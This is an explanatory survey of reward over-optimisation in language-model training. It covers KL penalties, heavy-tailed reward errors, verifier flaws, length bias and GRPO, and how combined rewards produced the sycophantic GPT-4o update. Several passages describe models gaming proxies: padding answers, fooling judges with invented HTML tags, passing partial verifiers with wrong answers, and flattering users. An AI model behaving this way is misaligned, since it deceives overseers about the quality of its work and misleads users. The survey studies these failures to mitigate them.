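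The original model also makes a large difference. Suppose it hardly ever padded, giving C 1% of the time and the other three answers 33% each. At β = 1.44, the trained policy then gives C only 1.8% of the time, and its mean quality rises from 1.32 before training to 1.81. The KL penalty works well here because the original model rarely gave the padded answer. But if the bonus for C were 4 points, C would score one point more than B and would become more likely than B once β fell below about 0.29.

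### Over-optimisation

The rise and fall in mean quality is a small version of a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The smaller models supplied the proxy reward, and the large model's "gold" score counted as the true reward.

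They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they found that the change in gold score fitted

- d × (a − c × d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d × (a − c × log d) for reinforcement learning,

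where a and c are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. Both curves climb, peak and come down again. The first returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, and the second at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but it peaked at almost the same distance.

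Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its weight, the gold score at a given distance from the original model didn't measurably improve. The penalised runs only settled sooner, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, widening the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to their training settings, and it comes from 2022 models.

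Stopping early still helps, because a run that stops near the peak produces a better model than one that continues. But this requires knowing where the peak is, and the proxy reward doesn't show it because it keeps rising afterward.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

Gao and colleagues also pointed out that a very small but well-chosen change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that how bad this can get depends on the tail of the reward's errors, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the chance of an error above x eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential. In a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors are still rare, but less so than in a light-tailed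 one.

Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x is 1/x², which is heavy-tailed. Under the reference model, one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of proxy reward on average, for a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A policy can gain as much with less divergence by using rarer answers with larger errors. One answer in a trillion has an error above 1,000,000, and giving those once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10 points, for a divergence of about 0.00015. Continuing this way keeps the gain at 10 points or more while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

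The trick fails when the error has a light tail. If the chance of an error above x is e^(−x), both of those moves produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model, because the extreme answers are so rare that making them even slightly common means multiplying their probability by an enormous factor.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that if the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but a true reward no better than the original model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. In the formula for the optimum, Z is then infinite, so no best policy exists at any β.

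Kwa and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. This fits the arithmetic of the four answers, where a bonus unrelated to quality would have dropped out. But independence is a strong assumption, and they say that real reward models seem to violate it. For example, a reward model that rewards padding violates it because padding tends to make answers worse.

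Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked light-tailed in most of their tests, though one test, on random token strings, was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from the original model to gain less than 0.03 points of reward. So those models were probably not at risk of the catastrophe. Kwa and colleagues warn that later sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, and note that capping the reward prevents the problem. Even where the bad policies exist, training may not lead to them.

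### What the penalty guarantees

A theorem also supports the penalty. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) show in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that maximising reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to a game. The policy tries to maximise reward while an imaginary opponent picks, from a limited set, the change that makes the reward as unhelpful as possible. A developer who adds the penalty is therefore preparing for the worst error in that set without having to specify it.

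Suppose a KL penalty has weight β, and let b be the error in the proxy reward (proxy minus true). If the average of exp(b/β) over the original model's answers is at most 1, the policy's true reward is at least as high as its penalised proxy reward. A larger β extends this guarantee to more errors. If the average is above 1, the true reward is still at least the penalised proxy reward minus β times the logarithm of that average.

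How useful this guarantee is depends on the error. For the four answers with equal reference probabilities and β = 1.44, the penalised proxy reward is 2.39. The average of exp(b/β) is (1 + 2 + 8 + 1)/4 = 3, so the guaranteed mean quality is lower by 1.44 × log 3, or 1.58 points, which makes it at least 0.81. The policy scores 1.14, which meets the guarantee, but the original model scored 1.00 without any training.

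### Better ways to measure distance

Other penalties can do better than the usual one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that a reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as the original model. Optimisation then takes the policy into situations where the correlation breaks down. They prove that, with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

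gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)],

where ρ is the correlation. If the bracket comes out positive, the true reward must have improved. The closer ρ is to 1, the less penalty the policy needs.

The distance in this bound is the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the policy's behaviour. It penalizes unusual behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. For an answer that the policy gives 1,000 times as often as the reference, the value being averaged is log 1,000, or about 6.9, in KL divergence and 999 in χ². In the heavy-tailed example above, both of the policy's moves have a χ² of about 100, so aiming for rarer and more extreme answers no longer reduces the divergence needed for the gain.

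Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the usual penalty, which compares the actions two policies take in a given situation, with one that compares how often the policies end up in each situation, called the occupancy measure. In one of their tests, a program gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes the actions only slightly, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, which a penalty on occupancy captures.

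The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) of five runs in each of the five test settings, using the best penalty weight tried.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
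| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Any of these penalties was far better than none. In the pandemic and insulin settings, the usual KL penalty prevented disaster but kept the policy close to its starting point. A χ² penalty on occupancy recovered most of the possible gain for insulin but little of it for the pandemic. For the chatbot, the difference was small. It gives one answer to one prompt and never reaches a second situation, so penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing occupancy, and only the switch from KL to χ² could help. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and occupancy to become important for language models that act over many steps.

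Picking the best penalty weight required the true reward, which developers don't normally have. But the occupancy and χ² penalties also tended to work over a wider range of weights, so a developer without the true reward would be more likely to pick a good one.

The penalty does not distinguish B from C, because they have the same proxy reward and the same reference probability, and the penalized objective depends on nothing else about them.

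### How far, but in which direction?

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) turn that observation into a theorem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check called the verifier accepts or rejects each answer, for instance by running a program against some tests. A wrong answer that passes earns as much reward as a correct one.

A penalty for straying from the original model can limit how far the policy moves, but it contains no information about which of the answers accepted by the verifier are wrong. Even a complete log of the training run, with every prompt, answer, verdict and update, lacks that information, because the log would be identical if the correct and incorrect accepted answers were swapped. Any adjustment to training that is worked out from the log alone and makes wrong answers rarer would therefore make correct answers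 rarer in the swapped case. Moya and colleagues conclude that no such adjustment, including a penalty on the policy, can guarantee fewer wrong answers without sacrificing correct ones. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so a given penalty may still work on a given task, as it did when the original model rarely padded.

The penalty works only if the original model's habits are better than what training would have produced without it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a case where they were worse. When a verifier only accepts or rejects, all accepted answers earn the same reward, so the optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps them in the same proportions as the original model. If a tenth of the accepted answers to a prompt were wrong before training, a tenth are wrong afterwards, whatever the penalty's weight β.

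Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny transformer, about 100,000 parameters, that learned the times table from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each of the 64 problems, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the right answer 44% of the time, and 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a penalty cut that share to about 2.5%. The problems shared the model's parameters, so learning to avoid a wrong answer on the 63 problems where it was rejected also made the model less likely to give it on the one where it was accepted.

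Raising the KL penalty's coefficient β to 0.3 brought the share of wrong answers back to the original model's level but cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Some of that loss probably came from answers that the verifier rejected, because at β = 0.3 the optimal policy has only about 28 times the original model's odds of giving an accepted answer rather than a rejected one.

The result was different when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer. Training on them then did nothing to discourage that answer, and at one learning rate the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points, so holding the model to its original proportions would have been better. Li and colleagues used a very small model and planted the wrong answers themselves, so the size of these effects may not carry over to large language models.

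Information from outside the proxy can help target the penalty at the proxy's errors. *GARDO* compares the proxy's ranking of each image with the rankings of two other reward models, and applies the KL penalty only where the proxy ranks an image much higher than the others do. It reports that penalising about 10% of the images is enough to prevent reward hacking. This assumes that the other reward models don't share the proxy's mistakes.

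Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers to check whether they are correct. In one test, a language model had to replace digits by a set of rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a right ending. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also pushed down the wrong answers found by the audits, 97.2% were correct, and auditing only a quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%. The audits identified which answers had an undeserved reward, so this offset depended on b itself.

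### Flat peaks and moving references

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation. They argue that reward hacking often occurs at a sharp peak of the proxy reward, where an odd bit of formatting might raise the score but a slight change lowers it again. True quality should vary more smoothly. Their method therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. This steers training towards flatter peaks without tying the policy to the original model.

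In one experiment, a small model learned to solve school maths problems, with another language model as the judge. The small model began at 37.5% accuracy. With no penalty, its accuracy fell to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it rose to 55.5%, and with gradient regularisation to 67.8%. In the same test, an even smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. When a simple rule replaced the judge, the KL penalty lowered this smaller model's accuracy to 44.2%, compared with 52.1% with no penalty and 56.2% with gradient regularisation.

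Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, an earlier method that keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, this amounts to a weaker penalty, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After ten rounds, the optimum is the same as for a single round with β/10. But resets beat every fixed β they tried when summarising Reddit posts. The model's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a stronger reward model, rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. They attribute this to the extra training after the reward levels off, when the policy settles on a flatter part of the proxy reward. Resets helped two of the three other models tested and made almost no difference to the third.

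The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits text very well. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might encourage hacking if the proxy also had a flat peak in the wrong place, though they didn't see this happen. Something similar happened in a toy problem that Moya and colleagues tried, where wrong answers became more common under gradient regularisation. This can happen because the gradient, like the KL divergence, depends only on the policy and the proxy. The language models in Ackermann's experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

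Developers have not settled on whether to keep the KL penalty. It was the industry standard for RLHF when Laidlaw and colleagues wrote in 2024. Ackermann and colleagues report that, for tasks with rule-based rewards, the 2025 recipes for Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo left it out so that the models could move further from where they started. The recipe for Moonshot's Kimi kept it to make training more stable. Li and colleagues, writing in November 2026, say that RLVR in practice often uses a small KL term or none.

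## Can a known bias towards long answers be subtracted?

Developers can apply a KL penalty without knowing what is wrong with the reward. With length, they know that reward models tend to favour long answers, and they can count the tokens in any answer exactly. If subtraction can remove any learned bias, it should be able to remove this one.

The bias starts with the people who compare answers. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that raters disproportionately favour longer answers. In the paper's test set, drawn from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless chat, raters preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so a reward model that only counted tokens would agree with them that often.

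Real reward models respond to more than length, but they still tend to favour longer answers. An ordinary one built on Qwen2.5-7B picked the answer raters preferred 80.7% of the time when that answer was the longer of the two and 56.9% of the time when it was the shorter. For one built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, so it did slightly worse than chance when raters preferred the shorter answer. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that more data of the same kind would not help, because the new comparisons would contain the same preference for length.

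Long answers might differ from short ones in other ways, so these figures don't prove that length itself raises the score. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested this on process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. They lengthened steps by repeating text or by having a language model rewrite them in more words, without changing their meaning or correctness. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

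### A fixed charge per token

The simplest correction subtracts the same amount for every token:

corrected reward = r(y) − α × length(y),

where r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y and α is the penalty weight. Zhao and colleagues credit this method to a 2023 paper by Singhal and colleagues, and compared it with their own.

A fixed penalty per token cancels the length bias only if every extra token earns the same bonus. When Zhao and colleagues plotted reward against length, the reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. Suppose the bonus grows by 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and then stays at 1 point. A penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels the bonus for answers of up to 100 tokens, but takes 5 points from a 500-token answer that gained only 1. A penalty of 0.002 points per token cancels the bonus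 at 500 tokens but leaves four fifths of it at 100.

### A fitted curve

Zhao and colleagues therefore fit the curve instead of assuming its shape. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. Then they train a small network, f, which sees only an answer's length and learns to follow the reward model's scores as closely as it can. Finally they train the reward model further to minimise

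preference loss + |ρ(r, f)|.

The preference loss is the usual one for predicting which answer people chose. The second term is the size of the correlation between the reward model's scores and the curve, and it is zero when the curve no longer helps predict the scores. The two networks are trained alternately, eight steps each, so that the curve is refitted to whatever bias remains.

The method uses the curve to retrain the reward model rather than subtracting it from a finished score. In the example with the four made-up answers, no length penalty could separate a good long answer from a padded one. Retraining can change which features the reward model responds to, so it could lower the padded answer's score more than the good one's. But the added term contains no information about which long answers are padded, so that information has to come from people's choices.

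The table compares four reward models: an ordinary one, one with a fixed penalty for length, one called ODIN that has separate outputs for quality and length, and the one trained against a fitted curve. Each was used to pick the best of eight answers and to label pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Each cell shows the average answer length in tokens, then the win rate against the starting model's answers, as judged by GPT-4. Because GPT-4 is also biased towards long answers, the win rate is statistically adjusted for length.

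| Reward model | Qwen, best of 8 | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, best of 8 | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 148, 68.3% | 254, 58.6% | 179, 62.9% | 267, 57.4% |
| Fixed charge | 144, 69.2% | 227, 57.7% | 158, 62.7% | 250, 57.8% |
| ODIN | 115, 71.4% | 244, 58.9% | 168, 63.5% | 214, 58.0% |
| Fitted curve | 125, 72.6% | 174, 62.2% | 123, 66.7% | 189, 59.5% |

The fixed penalty shortened answers by 3% to 12% and changed the win rate by a point or less in either direction. The fitted curve shortened them by 16% to 31% and raised the win rate by 2 to 4 points.

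Some of the bias survived. The Qwen reward model was still 8 percentage points more accurate when the preferred answer was the longer one, down from 24, and for Gemma the gap fell from 33 points to 3. Overall accuracy barely changed. But the ideal gap may not be zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer a longer answer, such as having asked for detail, so a reward model with no length preference might favour long answers too little.

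### A learned estimate plus a charge

Wordiness involves more than the number of tokens. Zheng and colleagues add a second network, the bias estimator, to pick up habits of style such as redundant phrasing. For a solution step with score r and length ℓ, their corrected score is

r × s − c × s − α × ℓ,

where s is the estimator's output, squeezed to lie between 0 and 1, and c sets the strength of the correction. During training, one term penalises any correlation between r and length while another rewards correlation between the estimator's output and length. Random noise on the estimator's input makes it harder for the estimator to learn what a step means.

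The first two parts of the formula combine into (r − c) × s. As s grows, this product rises for steps with r above c and falls for steps with r below c, so it doesn't act as a simple subtraction. With c = 0.5, for example, raising s from 0.6 to 0.9 moves a step with r = 0.9 from 0.24 to 0.36, and a step with r = 0.3 from −0.12 to −0.18. Only the last part of the formula, the plain penalty, always lowers the score of a longer step.

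Zheng and colleagues had the reward model choose among 16 solutions that Llama-3-70B wrote for each of the competition problems in MATH500. They then tried the parts separately.

| Parts in use | Correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 |
| Charge only | 43.2% | 495 |
| Estimator only | 44.8% | 525 |
| Estimator and charge | 48.0% | 370 |
| Estimator and joint training, no charge | 48.2% | 495 |
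| All three | 49.2% | 313 |

The length penalty alone made the chosen solutions shorter but no better, scoring 44.8% in the main comparison in *CoLD*, the same as no correction. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it removes useful steps along with redundant ones. Training the reward model jointly with the estimator produced most of the gain in accuracy, even without a penalty.

The gain also depended on which model wrote the solutions that the reward model chose from. When two weaker models wrote them, the full method shortened the chosen solutions by about a quarter to a third, but raised accuracy on MATH500 only from 37.0% to 37.2% for one model and from 30.4% to 31.4% for the other.

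### Scores that do not depend on length

Ideally, changing only an answer's length would leave its score unchanged. Wang and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance. Training for it directly would take pairs of answers that differ in nothing but length, and it is hard to write a 50-token version of a 100-token answer that is otherwise the same. They settle for a weaker condition, that the scores should be statistically independent of length. They sort answers into bins by length and train the reward model to minimise

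preference loss + λ × Σ MMD(P_m, P_n),

summed over pairs of bins. P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, λ is the penalty weight, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are.

Matching whole distributions is stricter than matching averages. In the four-answer example, the penalty that made long and short answers equal on average gave the long ones 1 point each and the short ones 2 and 0. MMD would be above zero in this case because the spreads differ. It would be zero if the long answers also scored 2 and 0, even if the padded answer got the 2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary for invariance but does not guarantee it.

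Requiring a score to be independent of length can also be too strict. If good answers really are longer on average, an accurate score will vary with length. A second version of the method compares bins separately within the preferred answers and within the rejected ones, which allows good answers to be longer. It also allows some of the bias to remain, since raters who like length helped decide which answers were preferred.

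Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B with both versions and plotted win rate against length. Both did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, and a larger λ made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. They also tested the method on a bias they had planted. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and at the start of the rejected answer in the rest. With an ordinary reward model, the trained system used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7% of test prompts. The plain version of the method cut this to 62.6% and the split version to 19.8%. Some of the remainder probably came from the starting model, which had already learned the phrase from the preferred answers.

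### Correcting length does not stop over-optimisation

Even a good length correction does not fix the reward's other errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues had found. Rafailov's group trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods at seven strengths of the KL constraint. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model, even though these methods use no separate reward model.

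Rafailov and colleagues then added a length correction to the training objective of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference, and the corrected model did better when the comparison allowed for length. But its win rate still peaked and then fell, and over part of the range it was below that of the uncorrected model. They conclude that the correction did not relieve over-optimisation and might have made it worse, because length is not the only thing a model can exploit. The experiment covered one task and one form of correction, on models that are small by current standards, but the reasoning does not depend on their size.

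They also measured how much of each model's change from the reference model could be explained by length. Length explained more of the change in smaller models and under tighter KL limits. They hypothesize that a model with little room to change learns the simplest features first, and length is one of the simplest. If so, a stronger KL penalty could make a model rely more on length relative to the other features it learns.

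### Answers that need to be long

A penalty per token applies equally to a hard proof and to padding. *ERR+* (2026) ran into this problem with a reward that adds up the drops in a model's uncertainty as it reasons. With no adjustment for length, long answers received more reward whatever their quality. Dividing the reward by length penalised hard problems that needed long answers, and dividing by the square root of length still reduced accuracy. Dividing by roughly the logarithm of length worked best.

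Other methods make the charge depend on the problem. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared several, including two that start from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

- RLOO-LP multiplies the reward of a correct answer by 1 − α × f, where f runs from 0 to 1 according to how long the answer is compared with other correct answers to the same problem.
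- ALP subtracts β × length × (the share of attempts at that problem that are correct), with a minimum share so that the charge never disappears. A problem that the model solves one time in eight carries an eighth of the charge of one that it always solves.

Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with length penalties of many different strengths. In many settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, one model scored 24.7% with a penalty, and its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens. Without a penalty, it scored 19.5% and averaged more than 12,000 tokens. Another model did as well or slightly better without a penalty. The best strength varied between models and methods, so developers have to search for it.

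Past the peak, a model's most frequent answer was still correct on more problems as its reasoning grew longer, but individual attempts varied more widely around that answer. Penalizing length reduces this variation but loses some of the improvement in the most frequent answer.

These experiments score answers with a check for correctness, which doesn't favour long answers, so the length penalty isn't offsetting a bias in the score. Yet models trained on such checks had been producing longer and longer answers.

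### A length bias in the training algorithm

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and the model's answers grew steadily longer. Many researchers took this as a sign of more advanced reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the growth to a factor in the algorithm.

GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one an advantage,

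A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of an answer if its advantage, A, is positive and lowers it if A is negative. But GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so it weights the answer's log probability by A / L, where L is the answer's length in tokens.

Suppose a group has two right answers, worth 1 each, and two wrong ones, worth 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

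| Answer | Length L | Advantage A | Push with the factor, A / L | Push without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Wrong, long | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 | −1 |
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 | +1 |
| Right, long | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 | +1 |

Both wrong answers get the same reward, but training discourages the short one four times as strongly. Over many updates, the model's wrong answers get longer. Among right answers, the same factor favours shorter ones.

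A developer who saw only that answers were getting longer might have added a penalty per token. That would counteract the bias towards long answers among wrong ones, but strengthen the bias towards short answers among right ones. Liu and colleagues instead replaced the divisor L with a constant, such as the maximum answer length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

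Liu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using competition mathematics problems. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising. Once the reward's rise slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers without reducing reasoning performance. Because they made both deletions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length factor.

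This bias seems to have been unintentional. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found that all five divided by answer length, although the published formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers kept this step from pretraining, where all the texts have the same length and dividing by it creates no bias.

It is less clear how much the factor matters in GRPO itself. *R²PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 school maths questions after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers had grown from 281 tokens to 295, while right ones had stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is usually small because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. It found a much larger effect in GSPO, a variant that has the same factor but discards more wrong answers than right ones from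 each update. The right answers then dominate the update, and in one experiment answers kept getting shorter.

Their repair, LUSPO, keeps the factor and multiplies each answer's contribution by L. Since L × (1/L) = 1, this offset cancels the length factor in the update for every answer that isn't discarded. This is possible because the unwanted factor appears explicitly in a formula, whereas a reward model's length bonus has to be estimated. On AIME 2024, LUSPO scored up to 2.9 points higher than GSPO with one model and up to 6.9 with another.

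Deleting the factor has become common. The training library TRL leaves it out, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* cites the finding by Liu, Chen and colleagues as the reason. The default version of GRPO in another library, AReaL, also omits it, according to inclusionAI's *grpo series*, and verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists the settings that turn it off. However, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's deletions make the updates noisier.

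## What happens when several rewards are added into one?

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday the company could see a problem. Late that night it softened the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

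OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, as well as changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post gives the weights or compares versions trained with and without each change, so the diagnosis is the company's judgement rather than an experimental result.

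Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

### Where the balance tips

If the primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check, something else was already encouraging it, and the earlier model flattered people less because the primary signal outweighed that influence.

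An example with invented numbers shows how little it can take to reverse the balance. Someone asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward gives the candid answer 3 more points, and the other rewards together give the flattering answer 2 more. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the candid answer leads by 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 point. Developers then add a thumbs reward that gives the flattering answer 4 more points. If its weight is w, and the old weights shrink in proportion to make room, the candid answer's lead becomes

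(1 − w) × 1 − w × 4 = 1 − 5w.

The balance tips at w = 0.2. At 0.19 the candid answer leads by 0.05 points and the best policy always gives it. At 0.21 it trails by 0.05 and the best policy always flatters. (A KL penalty would make the switch gradual.)

Testing each change separately can miss a reversal that appears only when the changes are combined. Suppose the candid answer leads by 1 point and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves a lead of 0.6, and any two leave 0.2, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

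OpenAI's change to the system prompt was another offset, since it left the trained model unchanged. The rollback went further and restored a model trained before the balance of rewards shifted. But according to OpenAI, even that model was trained on a mix of rewards in which one signal was needed to limit sycophancy.

### Policies that no weighting selects

More careful weighting might have kept GPT-4o candid, but there are some policies that no weighting would select. Suppose a developer is choosing among three policies and gives helpfulness a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w.

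| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum, w = 0.3 | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Answer with care | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The careful policy never has the highest score. It scores 4 at every weighting, while the two extreme policies score 10w and 10(1 − w). Those two scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. If the careful policy scored 6 on both goals, it would have the highest score for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

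The careful policy is still a reasonable choice, since neither extreme beats it on both goals. Policies with this property make up the Pareto front. On a graph of helpfulness against safety, a weighted sum can pick out only the points where the front bulges outwards, and (4, 4) sits in a dent. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that this limitation matters particularly when language models learn by reinforcement, and changes the weights during training to get around it. It is less clear how often the dents matter in practice. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) tested weighted sums against a method that can reach dents, and the two produced similar trade-off curves on a bias-reduction task.

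A constraint can select the careful policy. If the developer asks for the most helpful policy with a safety score of at least 4, the constraint rules out answering everything. Answering with care is then the best choice, because it scores 4 for helpfulness and refusing everything scores 0.

However, this works only if the limit applies to each response. If it applies to the average, a policy could answer everything 60% of the time and refuse everything the other 40%. Its average safety would be 4, which meets the limit even though six in ten responses score zero for safety. Its average helpfulness would be 6, which is higher than the careful policy's.

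Mixtures like this are a general feature of constraints on averages. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), shows that the best policy under such a constraint may have to choose at random, even though an ordinary reward can always be maximised without randomness. Szepesvári adds that randomness is hard to get people to accept. For example, a company that picks at random what each visitor to its website sees will have trouble explaining or answering for any particular result. But ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder, because even checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

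### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The usual way to train under a constraint is to use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. For the three policies, the objective would be

helpfulness + λ × (safety − 4),

where λ is the multiplier. It rises while safety is below 4, falls while safety is above 4, and never goes below zero. The developer chooses the limit, and training looks for the weight that enforces it.

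If λ were fixed instead of responding to violations, the −4λ would be the same for every policy and could be dropped. The constraint would then become a fixed penalty in an ordinary weighted sum. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this derivation to justify training with two fixed penalties.

Suppose λ changes by 0.05 for each point of safety below or above the limit, and training finds the best policy after every change. The best policy is to answer everything when λ is below 1 and to refuse everything when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, these two extremes tie with a score of 6.

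| Step | λ | Best policy | Safety | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Answer everything | 0 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 1.15 | Refuse everything | 10 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.85 | Answer everything | 0 | +0.20 |
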